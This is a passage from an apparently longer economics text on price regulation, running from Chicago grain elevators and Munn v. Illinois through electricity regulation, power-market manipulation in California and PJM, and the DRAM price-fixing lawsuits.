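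Elevators made money from mixing grain as well as storing it. Suppose an elevator received 1,000 bushels of wheat weighing 59 pounds a bushel, which the inspectors graded No. 2, and 1,000 bushels weighing 55 pounds, which they rejected. The mixture averaged 57 pounds, and all of it passed as No. 2. If the two grades differed by ten cents a bushel, the elevator made $100 from the mixing, compared with $40 for storing the whole lot. Munn & Scott, one of the largest firms, also committed outright fraud. It issued receipts for 300,000 bushels that did not exist, and it laid false floors near the tops of several bins and spread grain over them to fool inspectors.

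Farmers wanted state regulation, but Kens (2013), in *The United States Supreme Court and Business Elites*, identifies the Chicago Board of Trade, the grain merchants' exchange, as its strongest advocate. The board's members traded warehouse receipts, and needed to know that the grain was in the warehouse and of the stated quality. The board had tried to regulate the elevators itself since 1857, but the elevator owners were also members and weakened its rules. In 1870 the merchants and farmers together won a new article in the Illinois constitution. It required railways to deliver grain to any elevator their tracks could reach, which undermined the exclusive contracts, and banned elevators from mixing grades without the grain owner's consent.

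An act of 1871 added a maximum storage charge of two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen. The old rates were two cents for the first twenty days and half a cent for each further ten. A farmer who stored grain for less than three weeks saved nothing, while one who stored it for a month paid 2 cents a bushel instead of 2.5, and for two months 3 cents instead of 4. The limit was a flat figure, set without trying to work out what an elevator cost to build and run, whereas regulators later did work out such costs for electricity companies.

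### Munn v. Illinois

The owners called the act unconstitutional and ignored it. Illinois prosecuted Munn & Scott for operating without a licence and won a fine of $100. The firm agreed that it had also charged more than the maximum. It went bankrupt in 1872 after a failed attempt to buy up all the wheat coming into Chicago, but the new owners of its elevators continued the case. When the Supreme Court decided *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877, the case had become a test of whether a state could limit private prices. The owners relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process of law.

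Chief Justice Morrison Waite, writing for seven of the nine justices, began with a long list of trades whose prices governments had fixed, among them ferries, mills, inns and bakers. In 1820 Congress had let the city of Washington regulate the weight and quality of bread. Waite took his principle from the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that the owner of a private wharf could charge what he liked, but that the owner of the only wharf in a port could charge only a reasonable amount, because his property had become "affected with a public interest".

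The Court then asked whether Chicago's elevators were in the same position. In 1874 the city had fourteen elevators with about thirty owners, controlled by nine firms that agreed on prices every year. Grain from seven or eight western states had to pass through them on its way east. Waite called this a "virtual" monopoly, and compared the elevators to a gateway whose owners "take toll from all who pass". Owners who disliked the limits could withdraw their property from the business. Waite left the legislature to set the maximum price, and wrote that if it abused this power, the people should turn to the polls rather than the courts.

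Justice Stephen Field, joined by Justice William Strong, dissented. Field accepted that a state could limit prices when it had granted the seller some privilege, such as a ferry licence or a cab stand on a public street. Munn and Scott had received no such privilege and had built their elevator with their own money on leased land. Field argued that if public usefulness was enough, the state could also set the rent of every house, since people need homes at least as much as grain storage. He thought the power would reach the price of everything, "from a calico gown to a city mansion". He added that a price below the cost of keeping a property would destroy its value as completely as seizing it. A cap below 16 in the worked example carries this risk.

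After the ruling, the owners lowered their rates and began to cooperate with the state's inspectors, according to American Heritage. The price cap was probably not the only reason rates fell, because by then Milwaukee and Minneapolis were competing for the grain, and better rail connections allowed farmers to ship it through Chicago without storing it there. The saving of half a cent a bushel was also small, a little over 1% of the cost of getting grain to New York, while a farmer whose wheat fell one grade lost ten cents or more. The rules on inspection and mixing may therefore have mattered more to farmers than the cap did. There is no sign that the cap led owners to cut capacity, but no study separates its effect from that of the growing grain trade.

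### Necessity, few sellers and no practical alternative

The elevators were a strong candidate for a price limit for three reasons. People depended on the service, so they could not escape a high price by doing without. A handful of firms supplied it and agreed on the price, so they were probably restricting supply, and a cap could lower the price and raise output together. Customers also had nowhere else to go, so a high price would not correct itself by sending them to other sellers. Field's example of housing shows why necessity is not enough. People need homes, but a city with thousands of competing landlords has no cartel restricting supply, and a low cap there would discourage building.

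The courts stopped requiring all three conditions. In *Budd v. New York*, the Supreme Court upheld an 1888 New York law that limited elevators to five-eighths of a cent a bushel for unloading, weighing and discharging grain. It then upheld price limits on elevators in North Dakota, where about 600 along a single railway line competed strongly. In 1914 it upheld price limits on fire insurance, which was sold by many insurers who all charged according to an agreed schedule.

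In the 1920s a more conservative Court reversed direction and confined the "public interest" category to traditionally regulated trades and large monopolies. It struck down state limits on petrol prices and employment agency fees. In 1932 it refused to let Oklahoma treat ice-making as a public business, saying it was no different from the trade of a grocer or dairyman.

### A minimum price for milk

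Two years later, a case over a grocer's sale of milk ended the category. During the Depression, the price New York's dairy farmers received had fallen to little more than half their costs. A legislative committee heard 254 witnesses and blamed both excess supply and price-cutting. Dairies had to carry about 20% more milk than they expected to sell, because demand varied from day to day and milk did not keep. The surplus went into other products at a much lower price. Large distributors bore most of that burden, so smaller ones could buy milk more cheaply and undercut them.

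In 1933 New York created a Milk Control Board with power to set maximum and minimum prices. The board set a minimum of nine cents a quart in shops and ten cents delivered. Leo Nebbia, who kept a grocery in Rochester, sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, the minimum price of the milk alone. The act already barred discounts, rebates and package deals that brought the total below the sum of the separate prices. The railways' cartel had never found a reliable way to stop such hidden discounts, but New York could prosecute them, and it convicted Nebbia.

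The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Justice Owen Roberts conceded that the dairy industry was neither a public utility nor a monopoly, but held that the state could still regulate its prices. He wrote that there is "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public ...", and that being "affected with a public interest" meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry. A state could choose any economic policy that was not arbitrary or discriminatory. Under this ruling, a legislature that wanted to treat AI services as a utility, as some people now propose, would not first have to prove a monopoly.

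New York used the same power that had limited the price of storing grain to set a minimum price for milk. In the worked example, a minimum price of 55 would halve the sales of two sellers who compete on price and give them a cartel's profit, without their having to detect or punish cheating. But a cartel also restricts what its members produce, and the New York order did not, so farmers could go on producing as much as before while shoppers bought less.

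Justice James McReynolds made this objection in his dissent, comparing the scheme to a law that fought fires by making householders pour oil on their roofs. The committee itself had found that people were drinking less milk because they had less money, and higher prices would not help them buy more. The order also did not set the price that farmers received, so a distributor could still pay as little as a desperate farmer would accept. Nor would herds shrink soon, because farmers raised too many heifers when milk paid well, and the trend took seven or eight years to turn.

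The act did let the board help farmers by setting the price that distributors paid them and by revoking the licence of a distributor who kept the benefit of a price increase. McReynolds's criticism therefore applies more to the first order than to the whole law. Many farmers still shared his doubts. They had been on strike before the act passed and went back to work when it did, but Constituting America's *Nebbia v. New York (1934)*, an educational essay, reports that many then came to believe the fixed prices would benefit large companies and cooperatives at the expense of family farms. By August 1933 they were attacking guarded convoys of milk trucks and dumping thousands of gallons.

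The strikes show what farmers expected, not what they were paid. The committee had warned that dairy farming could not recover without a general rise in commodity prices, so even a later improvement in farm incomes would not prove that the minimum price had worked.

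## Electricity: regulated monopoly, then auctions among generators

American states used the power confirmed in *Munn v. Illinois* most fully in regulating electricity. They set up permanent commissions that examined each company's costs and set prices to cover them, whereas Illinois had written a flat price for grain elevators into a statute. Since the 1990s, many regions have replaced part of that system with auctions in which power stations compete. The industry, whose production is close to automated, has therefore tried both regulation and competition.

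### The bargain with the state commissions

An industry is a natural monopoly when one seller can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Local electricity wires are the standard example. In the first section's worked example, a price of about 16 covers the cost of one plant, but covering the cost of two takes a price of about 23. Competition would therefore either add the cost of an unnecessary plant or leave only one seller.

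From 1879 to 1907, American cities tried to control electricity companies by granting competing franchises, according to a history published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York created state commissions with much greater powers, and other states modeled their laws on Wisconsin's. The Wisconsin commission could fix rates, control capacity additions and sales of shares and bonds, and keep competitors out by requiring newcomers to obtain a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". It could also convert a company's franchise into one with no end date, which a city could terminate by buying the company's assets.

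The company accepted price control and a duty to serve everyone in its territory, and in return nobody could compete with it there. This protection mattered because a company cannot move its wires and power stations once it has built them. A city could wait until they were built and then force prices down to the cost of running them.

Most commissions came to set prices with the same formula, which economists call rate-of-return regulation:

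allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital)

Capital here means what the company has spent on plant, less the depreciation it has already recovered. Suppose a company has $1,000 million of capital, spends $200 million a year on fuel, wages and repairs, writes off $40 million of plant and pays $30 million in tax. If the commission allows a return of 8%, the return is $80 million and the company may collect $350 million in total. With sales of 5 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 7 cents each. The same method would give a price of about 16 in the worked example.

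### Critics and defenders

The formula repays operating costs without any profit, so shareholders earn money only on capital. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that if the allowed return is higher than the return investors require, the company can profit from buying equipment that costs more than it saves. Suppose investors require 6% and the commission allows 8%. The company could spend $10 million on extra equipment that would last 25 years and save $0.8 million of fuel a year. The equipment would cost $1 million a year, $0.4 million in depreciation and $0.6 million for investors, so buying it would waste $0.2 million a year. But the company could add $0.4 million of depreciation and $0.8 million of return to its prices, and subtract only the $0.8 million saved on fuel. Customers would pay $0.4 million more a year, and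 half of that would go to shareholders on top of the 6% they require.

In general, let a company earn revenue R from capital K, which costs r per dollar, and other inputs L, which cost w each. The commission limits its return, (R − wL)/K, to s, which is above r but below what an unregulated monopolist would earn. An efficient company would add capital until the last unit of K, compared with the last unit of L, brought in revenue in the ratio r/w. The regulated company stops at

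[r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the limit affects profit. This ratio is smaller than r/w, so the company buys plant as if it were cheaper than it is. Averch and Johnson applied the model to telephones and telegraphs. They added that a company could gain by expanding into a second regulated market even at a loss, and might drive out rivals there that had lower costs.

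Later economists looked for the Averch–Johnson effect in electricity. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, lists four studies from the 1970s, by Courville, Spann, Petersen and Cowing, that found signs of too much capital. The paper compares the Averch–Johnson account with that of the economist Paul Joskow, who pointed out that commissions fix prices until the next review. A company that cuts its costs before then keeps the savings, so it has a reason to be efficient. Defenders of regulation can also argue that commissions may refuse unnecessary plant, and that spare capacity prevents blackouts. Numerical versions of the Averch–Johnson model generally show lower prices and more output than an unregulated monopolist would choose, even with the waste.

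A second criticism was that the commissions made no difference. Stigler and Friedland (1962), in *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, compared states that had commissions with states that did not yet have them, and concluded that regulation had little effect on prices. But their estimates imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half, according to an account of Stigler's work by Chicago Booth, the business school where he taught. Later studies superseded these figures, so the 1962 article is better evidence that economists had not yet measured the effect than that the effect was zero.

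Stigler later argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, an idea now known as regulatory capture. Electricity offered some support, because Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had called for state regulation and exclusive franchises in 1898. *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, reviews later research. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the first states to regulate had low prices and profits, which suggests that the companies wanted relief from competition. In 2008 John Neufeld stressed the danger that corrupt city governments would squeeze companies that had already built their plant. State commissions protected companies against this, but the post reports that capture apparently reduced investment by more than that protection increased it. Carrigan and Coglianese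 object that Stigler's evidence never ruled out the simpler explanation that regulators were serving the public.

Britain tried to avoid the weaknesses of the American formula when it privatised its telephone company in 1984. On the advice of the economist Stephen Littlechild, the government let the company's average price rise each year by up to inflation minus a fixed percentage, X. If inflation is 4% and X is 3, a price of 7 cents may rise to 7.07 cents, whatever happens to the company's costs. The company keeps what it saves by cutting costs, and customers share the gains because X holds price rises below inflation. Britain later used the method for gas and for electricity networks.

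The two systems are largely similar, because every few years the regulator must choose a new X, and it can hardly do so without considering what the company spends and what return its investors need. The main difference is that under a price cap the company keeps its savings for a fixed and fairly long period. It also has a stronger reason to save money by letting service deteriorate, much as some bakers lowered the quality of their bread under the Assize of Bread, so a price cap needs rules on quality.

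### How a power auction sets the price

The case for monopoly was strongest for the wires. Once long-distance lines connected many power stations to the same customers, the stations could compete while the wires remained under price control. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, trace the change in the United States to 1996, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, ordered companies that owned transmission lines to carry other sellers' power on equal terms.

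In a typical auction, each generator offers an amount of power for a given hour and the lowest price it will accept. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when it has enough to meet demand. The last accepted offer sets the price paid to every accepted generator. A generator too small to affect the price does best by offering its power at its running cost. A higher offer would not raise what it receives, but could leave it idle in an hour when it would have made money. The difference between the auction price and its running cost helps cover its fixed costs.

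Critics of this design object that one expensive offer raises the payment to every station, including those that would have run for much less. Some propose paying each generator only what it asked for. But generators would then stop offering at cost and try to guess the highest price the operator would accept, and Lahvis and colleagues note that large companies may be better at guessing.

The auction works well only if no generator can affect the price. Suppose that a region has these power stations:

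| Owner | Capacity (megawatts) | Running cost ($ per megawatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Many small companies | 600 | 20 |
| One company, G | 300 | 50 |
| Several owners of old oil turbines | 100 | 200 |

On a hot afternoon customers use 840 megawatts whatever the wholesale price, because the price they pay doesn't change from hour to hour. If every generator offers at cost, G supplies the last 240 megawatts, the price is $50 a megawatt-hour, and G earns nothing towards its fixed costs. If G instead reports that a third of its plant is unavailable, the operator needs 40 megawatts from the oil turbines and the price rises to $200. G then makes $150 on each of 200 megawatt-hours, or $30,000 an hour, and buyers pay $168,000 for the hour instead of $42,000.

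G could do even better. The other owners can supply only 700 megawatts between them, so the operator cannot meet demand without G, which makes G what economists call a pivotal seller. If the rules allow offers of up to $1,000, G can ask for that on everything it has, sell 140 megawatts and make $133,000 an hour. At night, when demand is 580 megawatts, the cheap stations can supply everything at $20 and G has no power over the price. If six companies each owned 50 megawatts of G's plant, none of them would gain by withholding its share on the hot afternoon, because the other five could fill the gap.

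G has no agreement with anyone and needs no threat of retaliation. The small companies gain $90,000 an hour when the price goes from $50 to $200, three times G's gain. They cannot undercut G because their stations are already running at full capacity, so G does not face the secret extra selling by members that broke up the railways' cartel. This withholding is also not supply restriction as the first section defined it, because G is maximising its own profit and would make the same choice if it expected to trade for only one hour.

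Lahvis and colleagues quote a 2004 paper by the Stanford economist Frank Wolak, who found it "difficult to conceive of an industry more susceptible" to this kind of market power. Supply must match demand at every instant, storage is costly, a power station cannot exceed its capacity, and crowded transmission lines can cut a district off from cheaper power elsewhere. A grid operator facing an overpriced supplier cannot run down its stock or wait a week, as a shop could.

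### California, 2000–01

California opened its wholesale auctions in 1998. Its large utilities sold most of their gas-fired stations to five outside companies and then bought power back through the auctions. Retail prices stayed frozen for most households, so they had no extra reason to use less during a shortage. Joskow and Kahn (2002) report in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market* that wholesale prices in the summer of 2000 were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999.

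Natural gas and pollution permits had become more expensive, demand had grown, and neighbouring states had less power to sell. To separate the effects of these changes from those of market power, researchers estimated what the price would have been each hour if every generator had offered its output at running cost. This is a stricter standard than the first section's competitive benchmark, which allows sellers to hold back output when that is profitable in a single round.

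In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) applied the method to June 1998 through October 2000. During the first two years, prices were near the competitive level in months of low demand and well above it in the summers, as the example of G would predict. Spending on wholesale power then rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 21% of the increase to higher production costs, 20% to the larger margins that low-cost stations earn in any competitive market when the last station needed is expensive to run, and the other 59%, about $4.1 billion, to market power. In an earlier paper, *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), they had estimated the effect of market power at about 16% of the competitive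 cost. They called this a lower bound, and their data did not yet include the worst of the crisis.

Joskow and Kahn reached a similar conclusion. In the first version of their paper (2001), they found that ordinary market conditions explained a significant fraction of the rise, but that actual prices were still well above the benchmark. They also found that the five companies had kept plant out of the market in hours when selling its output at the going price would have been profitable.

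Such conduct does not show a cartel, because demand hardly responded to price and capacity was short, so each company could profit by withholding supply on its own. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, a paper published by the consultancy Brattle, accepts this reasoning for hours of high demand, but argues that the companies also coordinated, citing how their behaviour changed with demand.

An article from the Cato Institute defending the generators argues that comparing prices with running costs mismeasures market power, because nobody would build a power station that could never earn more than the cost of its fuel and upkeep. This is a sound objection to any rule that would hold prices at running cost, and it also applies to the first section's price of 10. It weakens the California estimates less, because they count the normal margins of cheaper stations as competitive. But the most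 expensive stations can recover their fixed costs only in a few hours of scarcity, so part of the 59% may have paid for stations that the state needed.

Knowledge Problem's *The Well-beaten Dead Horse in California* raises another objection, that the utilities had a reason to understate their demand in the day-ahead auction to lower the price there, and then had to buy the rest at the last minute. This works when power is plentiful but fails badly when it is short. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, in *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, agree that one buyer tried to use its size to push the price down, and say that rapidly changing rules kept traders from closing the price gaps between the two markets. The utilities' tactics help explain why so much trade moved to the last minute, but not why generators left profitable plants idle.

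Real power stations also take hours to start and cannot run below a certain level, which the simple benchmark ignores. Mansur's *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* tested the effect of these limits in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. For the first summer after restructuring, the usual method put actual production costs 13 to 21% above the competitive level. Accounting for the limits reduced the gap to 3 to 8%. These figures measure the waste from running the wrong stations, which is much smaller than the extra money buyers pay, but they are a good reason to treat any single estimate as approximate.

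In the summer of 2000 California's grid operator lowered its price limit from $750 a megawatt-hour to $500 and then $250. Prices rose again that winter, and generators could sell to neighbouring states where the limit did not apply. The utilities were paying far more for power than they could charge for it. Rolling blackouts began in January 2001, and the largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April. In June FERC extended price limits to the whole western region and tied them to the running cost of the least efficient gas-fired power station in use. It also required generators to offer all their available output. Prices then fell sharply.

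The order helped lower prices by making it harder and less profitable for generators to withhold power. The low price limit did not reduce supply, although it would have if sellers had already been offering all the power they could. But gas also became cheaper, customers used less electricity, new power stations opened, and the state had signed long-term contracts, which reduce a generator's gain from a high auction price. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the limits.

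### Data centres and the PJM auctions

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has rules against withholding in its auctions. If a generator fails a test of whether the market can do without it, PJM can replace its offer with one based on its costs. An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, watches for abuses. In the example, the rules would make G offer all 300 megawatts at about $50, which keeps the price down. The oil turbines' owners could still ask $200 when the region needs them.

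The rules appear to work for hourly sales of energy. Although the average price rose from $33.74 a megawatt-hour in 2024 to $50.73 in 2025, Monitoring Analytics judged the results competitive in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Fuel accounted for more than half of the increase. Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.35 of the 2025 price, about an eighth, to market power, a smaller share than in 2024.

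The capacity market has been far more troubled. PJM uses it to pay stations for promising to be available in a future year, because sales of energy alone may not cover the cost of owning plant. The price has risen more than elevenfold:

| Year beginning in June | Auction price ($ per megawatt per day) | Price in PJM's simulation without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28.92 | no limit in force |
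| 2025 | 269.92 | no limit in force |
| 2026 | 329.17 | 388.57 |
| 2027 | 333.44 | 529.80 |
| 2028 | 325.00 | 554.72 |

The last three prices are at a temporary limit that PJM adopted after Pennsylvania's governor complained to FERC. At $325 a day, a station receives about $119,000 a year for each megawatt, before it sells any electricity.

Monitoring Analytics described the results of the auctions for 2025, 2026 and 2027 as "not competitive" and cited "endemic structural market power". It tests whether the remaining sellers could meet the requirement without a given seller and the two largest others. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) records that the whole region failed this test in the July 2026 auction, so PJM limited the offers of all existing stations. But the market has failed the same test in nearly every auction since 2007, including the one that produced a price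 of $28.92. Lahvis and colleagues explain that PJM sets out to buy roughly the capacity it needs, which leaves little to spare if the largest sellers drop out. Sellers were therefore already indispensable before the price jumped, so their indispensability cannot by itself explain the jump.

The larger change was in demand. PJM attributes to data centres about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth it expects in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. The monitor estimates that including them in the forecast raised the total paid in the auction for 2026 by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%. Almost every station was already in the auction, so extra demand could do little but raise the price for all of them. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over the latest four auctions.

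There is little sign that owners have caused the shortage by withholding capacity. Existing stations must offer their capacity, and in 2025 PJM extended this duty to wind, solar and storage, which it had previously exempted. In the July 2026 auction, sellers failed to offer 279 megawatts of required capacity, down from 1,004 in the previous auction. PJM and the monitor can refer such cases to FERC to check for withholding. Even if sellers withheld all 279 megawatts deliberately, that was about 0.15% of the capacity on offer, while the region fell about 6,800 megawatts short of its target. Owners may still have market power, because they can ask high prices within their limits.

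High prices should attract new power stations, and pv magazine usa's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, a press release about the auction for 2026, argued that politicians should let them, after years of prices too low to reward building. So far they have attracted very little, with new stations and improvements to old ones adding 525 megawatts in July 2026. Developers wait years for grid connections and gas turbines, and the cost of building a gas-fired station has risen from about $1,100 a kilowatt in a 2022 estimate to as much as $3,000. They also don't know whether the forecast data centres will be built, or what the auction rules will be by the time a station opens.

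This weakens the usual case against a price limit. PJM warns that its limit can discourage investment, but in its simulation of the July auction without the limit, buyers paid $13.3 billion more and obtained only about 77 more megawatts. The simulation used the same offers, so it cannot show what developers might have built after several years of higher prices. For that year, though, almost all the extra money would have gone to stations that were going to run anyway.

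By August 2026, wholesale power costs in the region had reached $56.7 billion for the year, up 46% (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Monitoring Analytics wants each large data centre to bring its own new generation, under a contract that does not involve other customers. In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor also opposes letting local utilities build the power stations needed under the old cost-based formula, because their customers would have to pay for the plant even if the data centres never arrived.

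## Memory chips: three producers and the dispute over supply cuts

The data centres that pushed up PJM's capacity prices are also the largest buyers of memory chips. DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is a computer's working memory, which holds the data and instructions that a program is using (Fortune, 2026). According to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026), DRAM prices rose 683% between 2025 and May 2026, to nearly eight times their earlier level.

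Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all DRAM memory chips. They attribute high prices to demand for AI. A group of American buyers has sued them, accusing them of agreeing to keep supply short, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead.

### Why only three large makers remain

DRAM factories are highly automated. Overhead vehicles carry silicon discs called wafers between machines in sealed boxes through hundreds of steps, while people mostly maintain the equipment and deal with faults. The main expense is the plant. TechPowerUp reported that one Chinese newcomer was spending $5.7 billion on a single factory. Micron recorded about $7.8 billion of depreciation and amortisation in its 2024 financial year, roughly a third of all its costs, though these figures also cover flash storage chips.

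Memory chips from different makers are also nearly identical, as Bertrand's model assumes. Makers follow common standards, so a buyer can swap one company's chip for a rival's without changing anything else in the phone or computer, according to PYMNTS's *Samsung and Co Win Antitrust Appeal Over Memory Pricing*. When the industry has too much capacity, the price therefore falls towards running cost, until some makers cannot pay for their factories.

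This has happened repeatedly, and each slump has removed sellers. The caption of one lawsuit over prices around 2000, reproduced by FindLaw, lists Micron, Samsung, Mosel-Vitelic, Infineon, Hynix, Elpida, NEC and Nanya. Qimonda, formerly Infineon's memory business, became insolvent in 2009. Elpida, formed from the DRAM operations of NEC and Hitachi, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013. Nanya survives as a small maker. According to MUFG, the three large companies now hold 95% of the market.

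Newcomers cannot quickly take advantage of a high price. MUFG estimates that a new plant now takes three to five years, up from 18 to 24 months, because power, equipment and labour are in short supply.

### The cartel of 1998–2002

DRAM makers formed an explicit cartel while the industry still had many producers. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) dates it from 1998 to 2002. The US Justice Department charged the companies with agreeing on the prices they would quote to large computer makers, and with exchanging sales information to check that everyone kept to the agreement. Unlike the members of Albert Fink's railway cartel, they therefore had direct knowledge of one another's prices to particular customers.

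Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty. TweakTown's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron are being sued* reports that the fines totaled $731 million and that executives went to prison. TechSpot lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty, but Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators. The cartel ended in 2002, when the investigation began.

Buyers then sued. The law firm Hagens Berman settled one class action for $345 million in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*. Thirty-three states also sued. Samsung and a smaller maker, Winbond, settled for $113 million in 2007, and the remaining defendants later paid the states and private buyers $173 million, according to *California v. Infineon Technologies* (2020), a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General.

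### The supply cuts of 2016–18

In 2018 Hagens Berman sued again, accusing Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, which by then had 96% of the market, of restricting supply from July 2016 to February 2018. TechPowerUp quotes the firm's claim that DRAM prices rose by 47% in 2017, the largest jump in 30 years. The firm also claimed that the companies' conduct "changed abruptly" when the Chinese government began to investigate. Cartel members who feared discovery might well behave that way, but DRAM prices had risen and fallen many times before, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

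This time, in a case lawyers call *DRAM II*, the plaintiffs had no guilty pleas to rely on. Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the case in 2020 because he found it no more plausible that the companies had conspired than that similar companies in a concentrated market had followed similar strategies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal in 2022.

The ruling follows from the *Twombly* decision on telephone companies, and it also makes economic sense. Under Cournot competition, each seller limits its output for its own benefit. Three sellers facing the same slump will probably all cut back within months of one another, so the cuts alone do not show whether the companies talked first.

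### *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*

The events behind the current case began in late 2022, after demand for electronics slumped. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts within three weeks of each other, and Samsung followed on 7 April 2023.

Demand then recovered, but for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM chips that AI processors need. Micron has said that HBM uses about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. All three companies moved production towards it. *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair, estimates that SK Hynix now puts more than half of its DRAM wafers into HBM. Between April and June 2025 the companies also announced that they would wind down DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM that was still widely used. In December 2025 Micron said it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory to consumers for 30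 years.

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five states filed *Garciaguirre v. Samsung* on 25 June 2026. They claim that prices rose by 697% in 18 months while none of the three producers meaningfully expanded its output of ordinary DRAM. Their complaint calls the "scale and rapidity" of the rise "mind-blowing", according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). They want an injunction and triple damages, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026). James (2026) points out in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* that the main addition to the earlier case is the move to HBM.

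Vickers' *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged* (2026) reports that the companies asked the court to dismiss the suit as "essentially a repackaged version" of *DRAM II*. Judge Noël Wise refused on 14 November. At this stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether they plausibly suggest an agreement, so her ruling does not establish what the companies did. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) goes through her reasoning point by point.

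### Which allegations counted

The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement, such as a message or a witness. They must therefore show parallel conduct and plus factors, which are facts that are easier to explain if the companies agreed than if each acted alone.

Action against self-interest is one such factor. If one maker closes a plant while its rivals keep theirs open, the rivals take its customers and it ends up worse off. If all three close plants together, the price rises and all of them may gain. A closure that would make sense only with an assurance that the others would also close plants therefore points to an agreement. In an earlier case about musical instruments, the Ninth Circuit required the move to be so risky for a company acting alone that only a prior agreement could make it sensible.

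Wise first had to decide whether there was parallel conduct. The companies argued that Samsung had cut production about four and a half months after the others, but she did not think the delay was long enough to rule out parallel conduct. She found it in the production cuts, the move to HBM and the exit from DDR4. She excluded the claims about DDR3, an even older type, because the plaintiffs admitted that Micron had kept making it.

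Wise agreed with the companies that the move to HBM was not enough by itself, because by the plaintiffs' own account, HBM was earning more when the move began. Any company acting alone would have wanted to switch. William Blair estimates gross margins of 55 to 65% on HBM, compared with 25 to 45% historically on DRAM.

She gave weight to the claim that all three companies then signed long-term contracts to supply HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of ordinary DRAM. The original reason for switching wafers to HBM weakened once ordinary DRAM became scarce. With unchanged costs, an eightfold price would raise a 35% margin on ordinary DRAM to more than 90%. The actual rise would be smaller, since many buyers pay contract prices that lag behind the market, but a company free to move wafers back would still have had a strong reason to do so. The HBM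 contracts removed that freedom. Both practices also have innocent explanations, because AI companies wanted to be sure of their supply, and a seller that expects prices to rise has good reason not to fix them in advance.

Wise counted the closure of Crucial among the moves that a reasonable firm seemed unlikely to make without an agreement. It seems the weakest of these examples, because closing a brand changes who gets the chips and need not reduce the number made. William Blair describes the closure as an exit from a less profitable business. It would be stronger evidence of an agreement if the chips Crucial used to sell had not gone to other buyers.

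The plaintiffs claim that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants, and that nobody expanded despite record prices. Wise compared this with a 1990 petroleum case in which the Ninth Circuit observed that "Changes in refinery capacity are not readily reversible." A seller who cuts its price can raise it again next week, but a company that stops building while its rivals continue may lose customers for years, so it takes a larger risk if it does not know what they will do.

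The companies said they had left DDR4 on different timetables. Wise replied that, according to the plaintiffs, they had all decided to leave within the same quarter. The companies also said they had feared Chinese competition. Wise did not consider this because it was not in the complaint, and only the complaint's account of the facts counts at this stage. The explanation is reasonable, and the companies can raise it again with evidence.

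**Questions to customers.** In January 2026 all three companies allegedly began to ask buyers nearly identical questions about how they planned to use the DRAM they ordered. Wise wrote that these questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy". The companies said the AI boom was the obvious reason, but she noted that the boom had begun years earlier. The shortage was more recent, with memory stocks reaching critical lows in October 2025, according to MUFG. Sellers who must ration a scarce product have reason to look for customers who are hoarding it or ordering the same chips from several makers. That could explain why all three asked questions in the same month, but not why the questions were nearly identical, unless the makers copied them from a customer or bought them from the same adviser.

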